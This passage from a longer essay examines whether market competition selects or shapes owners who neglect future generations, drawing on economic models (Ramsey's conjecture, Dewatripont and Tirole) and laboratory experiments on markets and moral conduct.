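This result does not hold when prices cannot adjust. If a regulator fixes the price and buyers prefer the less ethical product, sellers can compete only by acting less ethically, so more competition makes conduct worse. For example, patients who want an unjustified sick note may go to whichever doctor will write one.

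A firm's need to cover its costs creates a more important exception. Once the price of paint falls below $8, the owner loses money on every can she makes responsibly, so she has to stop treating the waste or close. Dewatripont and Tirole find that under very intense competition, where buyers prefer the less ethical product, all suppliers end up close to the standard of the least ethical profit-seeking firm. One such firm can lower standards throughout a market of non-profit organisations that had previously behaved ideally. This can happen without the people running the other organisations becoming less caring or leaving their posts.

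Hart and Zingales have a different reason to doubt that competition drives out good behaviour. When a can sells for $10, shareholders who insist on treating the waste give up half of a $4 profit. At $7, burying the waste earns only $1 a can, so shareholders give up less by refusing to bury it, and more of them may vote to refuse. But treatment is now unprofitable, so refusing means closing the factory. Its customers will probably buy from firms that bury their waste, and the remaining owners will on average be less scrupulous. This would be selection by exit, which could happen even if firms did not promote callous managers.

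The critics' case is therefore strongest in industries where prices barely cover costs. Where firms have comfortable profits, even fierce competition may not harm ethical standards.

### Taxes, laws and the owners' resistance

The most direct reply to these arguments is that governments can make it expensive to harm later people. Suppose a tax adds $3 to the cost of each can of paint whose maker buries the waste. A can now costs $9 to make if the waste is buried and $8 if it is treated, so even an owner who cares nothing about the future will treat her waste. If the restrained and unrestrained firms faced similar taxes, they would soon behave alike, and the unrestrained firms would lose their advantage in growth.

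Venkatesh agrees that taxes and regulations could in theory make firms invest as if future people mattered. He is less hopeful about reducing how much firms discount the future. Governments might stop firms from sacrificing their own long-term profits by encouraging investors to hold shares for longer, but a firm that pursued those profits perfectly would still discount the future more than a planner would. He also rejects the economist Tyler Cowen's view that economic growth benefits later people enough to outweigh such problems.

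Venkatesh's main answer is that owners will resist. Capitalists tend to want lower taxes and less regulation than the average voter does, and they can fund campaigns, own newspapers or withhold investment. He cites Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's finding that American policy follows the preferences of the rich and of business groups more closely than those of average citizens. He accepts that states have passed child labour laws and environmental rules despite opposition from business. But living people, such as trade unionists and voters, tended to push for those laws in their own interest, and future people cannot strike or vote.

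The British Factory Acts, which limited working hours, support parts of both arguments. According to Marx, Parliament passed five labour laws between 1802 and 1833 without voting any money to enforce them. After Parliament passed the Ten Hours Act in 1847, manufacturers cut wages and organised petitions against the law, but it came into force the next year anyway. Workers had campaigned for it for years, and they had help from Tory landowners who wanted revenge on the manufacturers for the repeal of grain tariffs.

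Some manufacturers who had obeyed the Act of 1833 also wanted stricter enforcement, and complained to Parliament about unfair competition from rivals who broke it. This is how owners should behave if the constraint account is right. Firms that already treat their waste might similarly support rules today that protect later generations.

Venkatesh's answer therefore fits awkwardly with his story about the caring chief executive, who should welcome a law that also stopped her rivals. She might still oppose a law that foreign competitors could ignore, or one that would shrink the whole industry's profits. But she couldn't justify lobbying against a law that would stop everybody by saying "somebody else will do it anyway." Executives' character may therefore matter more in lobbying than in waste disposal, and critics who suspect that business promotes people indifferent to the future could look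 for evidence in the laws that executives try to block.

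## Theoretical arguments that markets favour patience and decency

Defenders of markets also make selection arguments. People who care little about later years tend to spend what they have, while people who care more save, so capital gradually passes to patient families. If this is right, at least the owners of capital tend to be patient, contrary to critics who say that capitalism puts short-sighted people in charge.

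### Why patient families end up with the capital

In a 1928 paper on saving, Frank Ramsey conjectured that a society whose households differ in patience would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

To see why, suppose a family has wealth *W* and earns a return *R* on whatever it does not spend, so that *R* = 1.05 means 5 percent a year. The family multiplies next year's satisfaction by a discount factor *b*, the following year's by *b*², and so on. The closer *b* is to 1, the more patient the family. Its satisfaction each year is the logarithm of its spending *c*, so every doubling of spending adds the same amount of satisfaction.

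An extra dollar of spending now adds 1/*c* to satisfaction. If the family saves the dollar instead, it has *R* dollars next year, and these add *bR*/*c*′, where *c*′ is next year's spending. Under the best plan the two amounts are equal, so *c*′ = *bRc*. The family achieves this by spending a fraction 1 − *b* of its wealth every year. The remaining fraction *b* earns the return *R*, so next year's wealth is

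*W*′ = *bRW*.

Suppose two families each have $1 million and earn a return of 5 percent. The first has *b* = 0.97 and spends $30,000 in the first year. The second has *b* = 0.95 and spends $50,000. The first family's wealth grows by 1.85 percent a year, while the second's shrinks by 0.25 percent. After 25 years the patient family spends more each year than the other, and after 100 years it has $6.25 million against $780,000. The ratio of their wealth is then (0.97/0.95)^100, or about 8, whatever the return is.

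If patient families keep accumulating capital, the return will fall below 5 percent, because each extra machine adds less to output than the last. Hayashi explains that at a constant interest rate, some households' wealth shrinks towards zero while others' grows without limit. If the rate can fall, it settles at the level where the most patient household just maintains its wealth. In the example, that level is about 3.1 percent, and the second family then loses about 2 percent of its wealth every year.

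Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, confirmed Ramsey's conjecture for an economy in which households cannot borrow. In the only unchanging state, the most patient household owns all the capital and everyone else lives on wages. This does not prove that an economy will ever reach that state, and economists later found versions of the model, with time divided into separate periods, in which impatient households never lose their capital for good. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, treated time as continuous, as Ramsey had, and proved that the most patient household always ends up with all the capital after a finite time.

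The difference between the two families is large enough to change the chemical firm's decision. The firm can treat its sludge for $10 million or bury it and cause $100 million of damage in sixty years. If the owners will have to pay for the damage, the patient family values that future cost at $16.1 million today and treats the sludge, while the other family values it at $4.6 million and buries the sludge.

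The result also weakens Venkatesh's complaint that investors discount the future too much. In Becker's model, the market interest rate falls to the most patient household's own discount rate, so an impatient majority cannot keep it high. Venkatesh notes that real interest rates seem to be falling gradually over the long term, which fits the model, although rates can fall for many other reasons. But patient owners have to hire managers, and a manager who expects to leave in a few years has little reason to be as patient as the owners.

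### Heirs, newcomers and wrong beliefs

The families in these models effectively live forever and never become more or less patient. But real fortunes pass to children, who may be spendthrifts. Suppose there are many families, half of them patient, and every 25 years the wealth passes to heirs whose patience is random. Patient families' share of the capital then rises from 50 percent to 63 percent within each generation and drops back to about 50 percent when the heirs take over.

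New arrivals have a similar effect. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin study an economy where people keep arriving with no wealth and existing households don't plan for them. In some cases the most patient people still end up with all the capital, but in others less patient people keep some of it. So Ramsey's conjecture describes a real tendency, but probably a much weaker one than Becker's steady state suggests.

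Beliefs matter as well as patience. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) showed that in complete markets, where people can insure against or bet on every possible event, only discount factors and beliefs determine who survives in the long run. Suppose that the two families bet every year on whether there will be a drought, and that the true chance is 50 percent. The impatient family knows this, but the patient family thinks the chance is 60 percent. The patient family's mistake reduces its relative wealth by about 2.0 percent a year on average, but its patience adds about 2.1 percent, so it still gains slightly. If it thought the chance was 61 percent, it would gradually lose its fortune.

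This would be good for later generations, because owners who wrongly deny that drums leak or that the climate is warming would lose money to owners who know better. But Blume and Easley also showed that selection for accurate beliefs can fail when markets are incomplete, and markets in events a century away are very incomplete. Hardly anyone can buy insurance today that pays out if a town's groundwater is polluted in 2120. Turnover among traders is another obstacle. In the model of *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020), newcomers with random beliefs keep replacing older traders, so beliefs never converge, and lucky traders can end up richer than smart ones.

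### Why long views have not won yet

The economist Robin Hanson applies the same idea to competition of every kind. In his blog post *Long Views Are Coming*, he argues that genes, cultures and organisations have always competed to control the distant future, but mostly with short-term behaviour, because planning far ahead is difficult. Foragers planned little further than a hunt, and it took a lot of cultural selection before farmers saved grain for the winter. Organisations today can carry out modest plans over a few years. Hanson expects that if competition goes on long enough, some of them will learn to plan over much longer periods and outcompete the rest.

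He calls this a "race to the top", because a nation, firm or family that learns to plan for a century gains an advantage over its rivals, so nobody has to make a sacrifice for the common good. This is the opposite of Marx's picture, in which each factory owner gains by ignoring a disaster that all of them can see coming.

Hanson argues that long views have not won already because careers reward the wrong people. A planner whose five-year plan fails may be ruined, but one whose fifty-year plan is going to fail can have a long and comfortable career first. He suggests using prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, to hold long-term planners to account. He also suggests freeing some organisations, such as investment funds that reinvest all their assets, from tight human control. By the formula above, a fund that spent nothing would grow 21 times as much in a century as the family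 with *b* = 0.97. Hanson admits that he is uneasy about powerful organisations whose preferences differ from those of living people.

Hanson gives no date for his prediction, so it is hard to test. It is also less reassuring for future generations than it seems. In a second post, *Long Views Are Competitive*, he says that a nation with a long view would attend to its fertility, debt and savings, and especially to how they compare with those of foreign rivals. Such a nation would take good care of its own future citizens, but it might see other nations' future citizens mainly as competitors.

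### The forester and her buyers

Markets can make people serve strangers in the distant future without caring about them. In an example that Venkatesh quotes, John Broome imagines a forester deciding whether to plant oaks or redwoods, which nobody will fell for centuries. She plans to sell the forest before she dies, so she thinks about what a buyer will pay. The buyer thinks about the next buyer, and so on, up to the person who will finally sell the timber.

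Suppose that in 200 years a redwood forest will sell for $8 million and an oak forest for $5 million, that each owner keeps the forest for 40 years, and that everyone wants a 2 percent annual return. The last owner will pay $3.6 million for the redwoods, the one before her $1.6 million, and the first buyer about $336,000. The young redwoods are therefore worth $152,000 today, compared with $95,000 for the oaks. If both cost the same to plant, even a completely selfish forester will plant the redwoods, which people will value more in 200 years.

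Venkatesh replies that the chain of owners may break. The state might expropriate the forest, a foreign power might colonise the country, or people might come to think it wrong to buy and sell land. If the chance of a break is 0.5 percent a year, the chain has a 37 percent chance of lasting 200 years, and the redwoods are worth only $56,000 today. The chain has almost no chance of lasting 10,000 years.

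This objection is strong for the very distant future but weaker for the next century or two. The risk of a break lowers the value of both kinds of tree in the same proportion, so the forester still prefers redwoods, but she spends less on them and becomes more willing to plant something that matures sooner.

Venkatesh's other objection, that no chain of owners can put a price on a public good, is stronger. If the chemical firm buries sludge on its own land and later buyers can find out, the land loses value, and even a selfish owner will take this into account. But if the poison seeps into a river, the people harmed downstream aren't buyers of the land, so their losses don't lower its price. The selfish forester likewise has reason to provide only for future people who will pay for what she leaves behind.

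### Honesty between people who meet again

In the eighteenth century, many writers thought trade improved people's character. Montesquieu argued in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that commerce and gentle manners go together, a view that became known as *doux commerce* (gentle commerce). Adam Smith told his students in the 1760s that the Dutch, who traded the most, were also the most faithful to their word. He attributed this to self-interest, reasoning that a merchant who makes twenty contracts a day has more to lose by looking like a cheat than he could gain by cheating.

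Albert Hirschman's survey *Rival Interpretations of Market Society* (1982) compares this view with the opposite one, that markets erode the moral habits they depend on. He thought both might be true at once, with commerce using up trust in some ways and replenishing it in others. Montesquieu's version of the favourable view is mostly that trading changes people's character, while Smith's is closer to saying that it constrains their behaviour, so that merchants keep their word whatever they are like.

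Smith's reasoning also connects honesty with patience. Suppose that a supplier earns $1,000 a year from a customer who would leave for good if the supplier cheated him. With a discount factor *b*, the supplier values all the later years' business at

$1,000 × *b*/(1 − *b*).

For *b* = 0.97 this is about $32,000, and for *b* = 0.95 it is $19,000. If cheating would bring in $25,000, only the patient supplier stays honest. An economy that moves capital to patient people should therefore have more honest merchants, even if no one becomes kinder.

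According to *The Moral Meanings of Markets*, supporters of markets have consistently emphasised that even greedy people can help themselves only by serving others. This argument depends on who the "others" are. Smith thought merchants were more honest than ambassadors because nations dealt with one another only two or three times in a century. The people who will drink the water sixty years after the firm buries its sludge are in a worse position than any foreign government. The firm earns nothing from them now, so they have no business to take elsewhere. By the formula above, even endless patience gives the firm no reason to treat them well. It can lose business over the sludge only if today's customers, workers or investors object on their behalf.

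### When other people's scruples count

Dewatripont and Tirole show that such objections can be effective. Suppose the owner of the paint factory, who can treat her waste for an extra $2 a can, cares nothing about later people. To deal with a clean firm, her workers would accept wages 50 cents a can lower, her investors would accept a return 50 cents a can lower, and her customers would pay $1.20 a can more. She would gain $2.20 a can by treating the waste, which is more than the $2 she would spend, so she treats it. In this model, a firm's conduct depends on the combined concern of everyone involved, so selection for callous owners matters less if the others care enough.

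In this model, fiercer competition often leaves conduct unchanged and can even improve it. If a regulator fixes the price and customers prefer clean paint, firms can compete only by behaving better. Even if price wars force scrupulous owners down to the standard of the least scrupulous, the concern of workers and investors still affects how firms behave.

The kind of scruple an owner has also matters. Someone who thinks it wrong to poison a river, whether with one drum or a thousand, might give up $30,000 a year to avoid doing it. She treats her waste if she sells 10,000 cans and treatment costs $20,000, but not if she sells 20,000 cans and it costs more than $30,000. Dewatripont and Tirole point out that for such owners, the effect of competition depends on how it changes the size of each firm. Conduct improves when new firms enter and share the same customers, but gets worse when competition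 lets each firm sell more.

Two replies question how much of this applies to real markets. Baland and Ferroni (2026), in *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, assume that customers know how an industry behaves on average but not how each firm behaves. With ten paint makers, one firm that treats its waste improves the average only a tenth as much as all ten would. It can therefore charge only 12 cents more, instead of $1.20. Treatment now brings in $1.12 a can and costs $2, so the indifferent owner buries the waste. The more competitors there are, the less each gains by behaving well. For drums that will not leak for sixty years, it seems more likely that customers know only the industry average, unless a trustworthy label tells them which firms treat their waste.

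Ponthière and Stevens (2024), in *The Morality of Markets. A Critique*, stress that firms need to break even. In their numerical example, customers care about conduct, and a virtuous firm competes with one whose owner does not care at all. The indifferent firm's conduct scores 1. The virtuous firm scores 1.75 under mild competition, but as competition grows it can no longer cover its costs, and its score drops to 1.57, 1.34 and finally 1.11. Ponthière and Stevens also doubt that people express all their moral concern when they shop.

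They contrast Dewatripont and Tirole with the economist William Baumol, who argued in 1991 that competition prevents firms from doing much good voluntarily. Baumol did not mind this, because he found the idea of company managers setting society's goals frightening. He thought a responsible firm was one that did not lobby aggressively to undermine laws meant to encourage good conduct.

### Whether growth makes up for the harm

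According to Venkatesh, Tyler Cowen defends markets by arguing that growth compounds, so small increases in the growth rate do enormous good to people in the distant future, and that market economies have grown fastest. If incomes grow by 2 percent a year, people a century from now will be 7.2 times as rich as we are, compared with 2.7 times at 1 percent. Cowen concludes that markets look better the more weight we give to the relatively distant future. This argument does not depend on anyone's character, so a callous executive who speeds up growth might do more for later generations than a kind one who slows it down.

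Venkatesh has four objections. First, much else happened while capitalism spread, including scientific breakthroughs, the use of fossil fuels and the spread of democracy, so it is hard to say what caused the growth. He accepts that comparisons such as North and South Korea are some evidence for Cowen. Second, a system that produced fast growth in the past may not do so in future. Third, growth cannot compound forever. He cites the philosopher William MacAskill's calculation that 2 percent growth for 10,000 years would give 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Fourth, growth may not make people much happier once they are rich, and it has brought factory farming, nuclear weapons and climate change along with modern medicine.

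For someone worried about the next two centuries, the third objection matters little, but the danger from new technology matters a great deal. If looser rules raise growth from 2 percent to 2.1 percent a year, people will be about 10 percent richer after a century. But if those rules also add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of human extinction, the risk over the century rises by nearly 10 percentage points. Few people would accept that trade. Cowen's argument is much stronger for harms that later people can survive and might pay to clean up, such as a polluted river.

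### Patient but not generous

Ramsey's conjecture concerns families who save for themselves and their heirs, which they can do for centuries without caring about anyone else's descendants. Blume and Easley (2007) open *Market Competition and Selection* with the economist Armen Alchian's remark that survival depends on realised profits, whatever reasoning or motives produced them. So a wish to help strangers gives a family no advantage in itself, and is a disadvantage if it lowers the return on the family's capital.

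Suppose four families start with $1 million each. Two are patient (*b* = 0.97) and two are impatient (*b* = 0.95). One family of each kind invests only in firms that avoid harming later generations, and earns 3 percent a year instead of 5.

| Family | Wealth after 100 years | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Patient, invests in anything | $6.25 million | 78% |
| Patient, avoids harmful firms | $910,000 | 11% |
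| Impatient, invests in anything | $780,000 | 10% |
| Impatient, avoids harmful firms | $110,000 | 1% |

The patient families' share of the capital rises from 50 percent to 89 percent, while the share held by families that avoid harmful firms falls from 50 percent to 13 percent. The same process causes both changes, so anyone who uses it to show that markets favour patience must also accept that it works against costly restraint. Critics must drop the complaint that the winners are short-sighted.

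Selection on empathy would be much weaker than selection on patience. If people low in empathy own 60 percent of the capital that is invested in any firm, harmful or not, and 40 percent of the capital that avoids harmful firms, their share of the total rises only from 50 percent to about 57 percent. A family can also be generous without slowing the growth of its fortune, by spending less on itself. If it spends 3 percent of its wealth a year, it can use half of that on flood defences for strangers and live more modestly on the rest.

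Patience can also make an owner's concern for others more effective. Suppose the firm will never have to pay for the damage from its sludge, and its owner discounts other people's losses at the same rate as her own. If she is patient, she treats the sludge if she gives strangers' losses at least 62 percent of the weight she gives her own. If she is impatient, she buries it even if she gives their losses full weight, because she values $100 million of damage in sixty years at only $4.6 million today. But people need not discount this way, and Law and her colleagues found that students' generosity to socially distant people predicted their concern for future generations better than their patience did.

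Like the foresight of Veblen's owner, patience benefits later generations most where the law makes owners or their estates pay for the damage they cause. Such a law would prevent more harm when patient families hold more capital.

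## Laboratory experiments on markets, competition and moral conduct

Theorists who disagree about whether competition makes people behave worse usually start from different assumptions, such as whether prices can adjust or whether customers care. Experimenters can avoid some of this by randomly assigning similar people to a market or to a decision outside it and comparing what they do. These experiments can show whether a market constrains or changes ordinary people, at least for an hour or two, but not what kind of person goes into business or wins promotion, because chance decides who enters the market.

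### Ten euros or a mouse

In 2012 the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered students in Bonn money to let a mouse die, and published the results as *Morals and Markets* (2013). The mice were healthy, and the students learned only afterwards that laboratories had no more use for the animals and would have killed them all. The experimenters bought every mouse that a participant chose to save, according to the University of Bonn's press release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013).

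Some participants decided alone whether to take 10 euros or save the mouse. Others bargained in pairs over how to split 20 euros. The seller in each pair started with the mouse, and if the seller and buyer agreed on a price, they took the money and the mouse died. The pairs bargained for ten rounds, and the experimenters carried out the result of one round, chosen at random.

*Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020) reports that 57 of the 124 people who decided alone (46.0 percent) took the 10 euros. Of the 36 sellers, 26 (72.2 percent) accepted 10 euros or less. *Homo Moralis* (Deckers, Falk and colleagues, 2021) reports that the share was 76 percent in larger markets with seven buyers and nine sellers.

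Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. Luetge and Rusch objected in a letter to *Science*, "The Systematic Place of Morals in Markets" (2013), that this did not show which alternative to markets would do less damage. Falk and Szech replied that they were studying harm to third parties, who suffer from a trade without taking part in it, and were not attacking market economies as such. People not yet born are third parties to almost everything firms do today.

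Falk and Szech also suggested why trading might weaken people's scruples. Traders see others making the same deals, and they can share the guilt with a partner. In a large market, they can tell themselves that someone else would trade if they did not, an excuse economists call "replacement logic".

In *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, Breyer and Weimann (2014) pointed out that 47.7 percent of the mice died in the paired bargaining, hardly more than the 45.9 percent that died when people decided alone. Falk and Szech had argued that if traders were as scrupulous as people deciding alone, both members of a pair would be willing to let a mouse die only about 21 percent of the time (0.459 × 0.459). Breyer and Weimann replied that this figure is too low, because someone who insists on 13 euros can still trade with someone who will settle for 7.

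Either member of a pair could save the mouse by refusing to agree. Scrupulous people seldom have such a veto in real markets, because a willing seller can usually find another buyer.

### One decision or ten

People who decided alone chose once, while sellers had ten rounds, and Falk and Szech classified each seller by the lowest price they would accept in any round. A seller who held out for nine rounds and gave in once therefore counted as willing. If 46 percent of people would always accept, and each of the others had a 6.4 percent chance of giving in during any one round, 72 percent would accept at least once in ten rounds, even if the market had no effect on anybody.

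Bartling and colleagues ran an experiment with 604 students in Zurich. A donation of 60 Swiss francs, enough for a basic operation on a leprosy patient in India, was at stake. In the market version, two students had three minutes to agree on how to split 20 francs, and if they agreed, the experimenters did not make the donation. In the version without a market, one student decided which splits to accept, and a second student had no say but received the rest of the money. Some students in each version played one round and others played ten.

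The table shows the share of students who would give up the donation for 10 francs or less. For students who played ten rounds, it uses their lowest price.

| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Outside a market | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| In a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Comparing one round outside the market with ten rounds inside it reproduces Falk and Szech's gap (41.2 versus 74.5 percent). But when the number of rounds was the same, the market made almost no difference over one round and only a small, statistically insignificant difference over ten.

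Part of the effect of repetition comes from how the share is calculated. When Bartling and colleagues used each student's median price over the ten rounds instead of the lowest, the share fell to about 57 percent, both inside and outside the market. This is still well above 41 percent, so repetition also seems to change what people typically do.

Of the 98 students who made ten decisions outside the market, 41 named the same price every time. About 41 percent of these students accepted 10 francs or less, the same share as among students who decided only once. Of the 57 whose price varied, 42 percent would take 10 francs or less in their strictest round, and 89 percent would in their most lenient round.

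Bartling and colleagues suggest that people may have wavered because a good deed in one round made them feel entitled to a selfish one later, which psychologists call moral licensing, or because they acted selfishly expecting to make up for it later. They do not claim to have proved either explanation. The share who accepted stayed roughly level from the first round to the last, so people do not seem to have gradually hardened. Breyer and Weimann had already noted another possible reason: each of the ten rounds had only a one-in-ten chance of counting. This reduces the expected money and the expected harm in the same proportion, but it may make both feel less real.

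A manager may face the same kind of decision hundreds of times. If repetition alone weakens people's scruples, it should do so as much in a state-owned factory as in a private one, and critics could not blame the profit motive.

Still, these results do not rule out an effect of markets. With about 100 people in each group, the margin of error on each comparison is around 13 percentage points. The students outside the market could also tell themselves they were taking the money partly for their partner's sake, so they had one of the excuses a market provides. Bartling and colleagues say only that less is known about markets and morals than people had thought.

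### Forty-five experiments on the same question

If changing the number of rounds can remove the effect of a market, other details of an experiment may matter just as much. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, therefore invited research teams to design their own tests of whether competition affects moral behaviour. They randomly chose 50 of the 95 proposals, and 45 teams delivered a working experiment. They then randomly assigned 18,123 online participants to these experiments.

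The designs varied widely. In one experiment, participants received 10 pence for each puzzle they reported solving. Those in the competitive version could win another 70 pence by reporting more than a rival. In another experiment, some participants competed for a £10 prize in a dull task with sliders, and then everyone decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity.

On average, competition made people behave slightly worse (*d* = 0.09). If we randomly picked one participant who had competed and one who had not, the one who had competed would behave worse about 52 percent of the time. This average is more trustworthy than one drawn from published studies because Huber and colleagues reported every experiment they ran, including those that found no effect.

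The effect varied a great deal between designs, with a standard deviation of about 0.17 even after Huber and colleagues allowed for chance. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. Four of the 45 experiments gave strong evidence of harm and one gave strong evidence of improvement. Whether participants could cheat or give money away, and whether the winner got a prize, explained little of the variation. Huber and colleagues found no clear average effect in the half of the designs that other teams had rated as more informative.

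These participants competed with strangers for small sums, in sessions meant to last at most fifteen minutes. A manager who might lose her job if her division falls behind is under much more pressure, so the average effect is probably weak evidence of how she would behave.

Medical Xpress' *Does competition make us less moral?*, an article by a member of one of the 45 teams, describes an experiment in which pairs of people competed at guessing numbers and then each played a game that tested their honesty. The losers became more dishonest (*d* = 0.34), while the winners did not change, a difference that the average does not show. The team found this while exploring its data, and nobody had yet replicated it when the article appeared.

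If the finding holds up, it fits Shleifer's argument that people behave less ethically when competition reduces their incomes. It fits less well with the idea that success in business corrupts people, since the winners were as honest as before. We should then expect the worst conduct in struggling firms rather than among the executives who have risen furthest.

### When somebody else would do it anyway

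Other experimenters have directly varied whether one person's refusal could prevent the harm, which Huber and colleagues did not compare across designs. It seems to matter a great deal. The same consideration persuaded the successor in Venkatesh's story about Alphabet to release the dangerous product.

Sutter, Huber and colleagues (2019), in *Where to look for the morals in markets?*, had 640 students in Innsbruck trade in groups of ten. Each trade gave a buyer and a seller 21.40 euros to divide. In half of the markets, it also cancelled a donation of the same amount for measles vaccine. When no donation was at stake, the students made nearly every possible trade. When a donation was at stake, they made 67 percent of the possible trades in markets with five buyers and five sellers, but 93 percent in markets with six buyers and four sellers.

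When six buyers compete for four sellers, a buyer who refuses to trade makes room for another. Sutter and colleagues estimate that each person who refused prevented about 1.1 trades per round on the side of the market with fewer traders, but about 0.1 on the crowded side, an effect that could have been due to chance.

Sutter and colleagues also corrected Falk and Szech's argument that falling prices in the larger mouse markets were a further sign of moral decline. Those markets had more sellers than buyers, and in Innsbruck prices fell under that condition even when trading harmed nobody.

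In these experiments each trader could make at most one trade per round. In real markets a firm can often expand to take the business that another firm turns down. Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2020), in *Morals in multi-unit markets*, tested what difference this makes. They put five buyers and five sellers in each market, and every trade cancelled a donation of €1.50 for measles vaccine. The first trades were worth several euros to the two traders together, but the last ones were worth only 20 cents.

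| Limit on each trader | Share of possible trades made | Share of traders who tried to make the 20-cent trades |
|---|---|---|
| One trade | 75.5% | 16% |
| Three trades | 78.3% | 32% |
| No limit | 99% | 83% |

In a market with a limit, the other traders cannot completely make up for someone who holds back. Without a limit, any other trader can, and the students in that market traded almost exactly as if they cared nothing about the vaccine. Yet when they decided alone, only 9 percent of them would cancel a donation for 20 cents.

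Ziegler and colleagues also asked traders how many others they thought would try to make the next trade. Those who expected more others to try were more likely to trade themselves, which is consistent with the replacement logic. Afterwards, traders in all three kinds of market still rated giving up a donation for a euro as somewhat inappropriate on average, although most of those in the unlimited market had tried to do it for less than that.

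These experiments also provide some evidence against Bartling and colleagues' conclusion. Ziegler and colleagues had a separate group repeat private decisions as often as the others traded. Even where each trader could make only one trade, 62 percent of traders gave up a donation for €1.50 or less in the first round, compared with 49 percent of those who decided privately. Over four rounds, 89 percent of traders did so at least once, compared with 59 percent of the private group. The first-round difference was only marginally significant, and the four-round difference again depends on each person's most selfish choice, but together they suggest that markets have some effect beyond repetition.

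Concern for others survives better in markets where each buyer's choice changes the outcome. Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, studied markets that offered a fair product and an unfair one. According to Ziegler and colleagues, both kinds of product stayed on the market. Swiss buyers chose the fair product 14 percentage points less often in the market than when they decided individually, though this difference was not significant in every analysis. The drop was slightly larger among Chinese buyers. Each person could buy only one item, so choosing the fair product could not let somebody else buy the unfair one instead.

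A responsible paint maker's rivals determine whether she resembles these buyers or the unlimited traders. If she treats her waste and keeps her customers, less poison goes into the ground. But if she has to raise her price and a rival with spare capacity takes the sales, just as much waste ends up there, and she loses money without preventing any harm. Dewatripont and Tirole's result that more competitors need not worsen conduct assumes that owners care about harm in proportion to their own sales. An owner who cares only about the total amount of poison has much less reason to treat her waste when her rivals can expand.

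The possible victims in these experiments were mice, leprosy patients and children who needed vaccines, rather than people not yet born, and the participants knew exactly what the victims would lose. Ziegler and colleagues even reminded their traders of the consequences after each trade. Company directors get no such reminder about drums that will leak in sixty years, so they may set aside their scruples more easily. Games in which one group decides what to leave for the next can test more directly how people treat future generations.

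### Whether the least scrupulous traders take over

Ziegler and colleagues also came close to testing selection. In an unlimited market, people who care little about the vaccine can keep trading after everyone else has stopped. They would end up with most of the business even if the market changed nobody's values, much as critics of capitalism expect callous owners to do.

This happened only to a small extent. Ziegler and colleagues split the students into a more and a less scrupulous half based on their earlier private decisions. In the unlimited market, 94 percent of the less scrupulous half and 72 percent of the more scrupulous half tried to make the 20-cent trades.

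In a further experiment, Ziegler and colleagues formed some groups only from people with middling scruples and told them so. Other groups contained only the most and least scrupulous people. If the least scrupulous traders drove the result, the middling groups should have traded less, but both kinds of group traded about as much as the original unlimited market. They conclude that removing the worst actors from such a market may achieve little as long as others can replace them. They doubt, for example, that dissolving the drug company Purdue Pharma will end the American opioid crisis.

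One would expect this if pressure to act alike left few differences in behaviour for selection to act on. But the difference between 94 and 72 percent could matter if it determined who got promoted. Suppose a firm promotes only people who make such trades and does this ten times, while nobody's behaviour changes. The less scrupulous group would then grow from half of the candidates to more than 90 percent. A short trading experiment cannot show whether firms promote people this way.

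Other evidence also suggests that markets affect many kinds of people. Deckers and colleagues reanalysed the choices of 310 participants in the mouse experiment. Men were more willing than women to let a mouse die (62 percent against 45), and people without siblings were more willing than people with them, but the market raised willingness in all these groups. Only people who were good at solving unfamiliar problems seemed less affected by the market, and the evidence for this was weak. In Innsbruck, Sutter and colleagues found that students who gave more to a stranger in a separate game did not make fewer harmful trades. Students who disliked giving to charity made more harmful trades, as did those on the political right.

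None of these is a measure of empathy. Deckers and colleagues also raise the possibility that easily corrupted people choose to work in corrupting institutions, which would make matters worse. They could not test this, because Falk and Szech had assigned people to the market at random. Experiments with bankers, who chose their profession, come closer to testing it.

The markets also changed people slightly, which is some evidence of formation. Before trading, the students in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments wanted an average of €1.42 to cancel a €1.50 donation. After trading in the unlimited market, they wanted about 20 cents less, while students who had only repeated private decisions wanted 6.5 cents less. The researchers measured this during the same session, so the effect may have worn off by the following week.

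Traders who could make several trades also thought worse of one another afterwards, and greatly underestimated how much the typical participant cared about the vaccine. One participant wrote, "Today, my faith in humanity has taken a giant blow." Yet nine in ten people in the unlimited market would have refused a 20-cent deal in private. Critics may be making the same mistake when they see firms in a fiercely competitive industry burying their waste and conclude that heartless people run them.

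## Games in which one generation decides for the next

In experiments on this subject, a "generation" is a group of people who play before or after other groups. The later players are alive and can lose only a little money, but like people not yet born, they cannot bargain with the earlier players, repay them or punish them. Because the games involve no firms, prices or promotions, they can show how people treat their successors without the threat of being ruined by a competitor, and whether more generous people treat their successors better.

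### How a minority empties the pool

*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) introduced a game that several later teams have copied. Five people share a pool of 100 units, and each may take up to 20. If they take 50 or less in total, the pool refills for the next five people. If they take more, all later groups get nothing. After each group, there is an 80 percent chance that another will follow. A player earns most by taking 20, but the pool lasts if everyone takes 10.

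Hauser and colleagues started 20 such pools. Although 68 percent of the players took 10 units or less, only 4 of the 18 pools that should have passed to a second group were still full. Two reached a third group, and none reached a fourth. If each player has a 68 percent chance of taking 10 units or less, all five do so only about 15 percent of the time. One person who takes 20 ruins the pool unless the others take less than their share.

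Choosing kinder players would not have solved the problem. Even if 90 percent of people limited what they took, all five members of a group would do so only 59 percent of the time, and a pool would have only a 7 percent chance of surviving five groups in a row.

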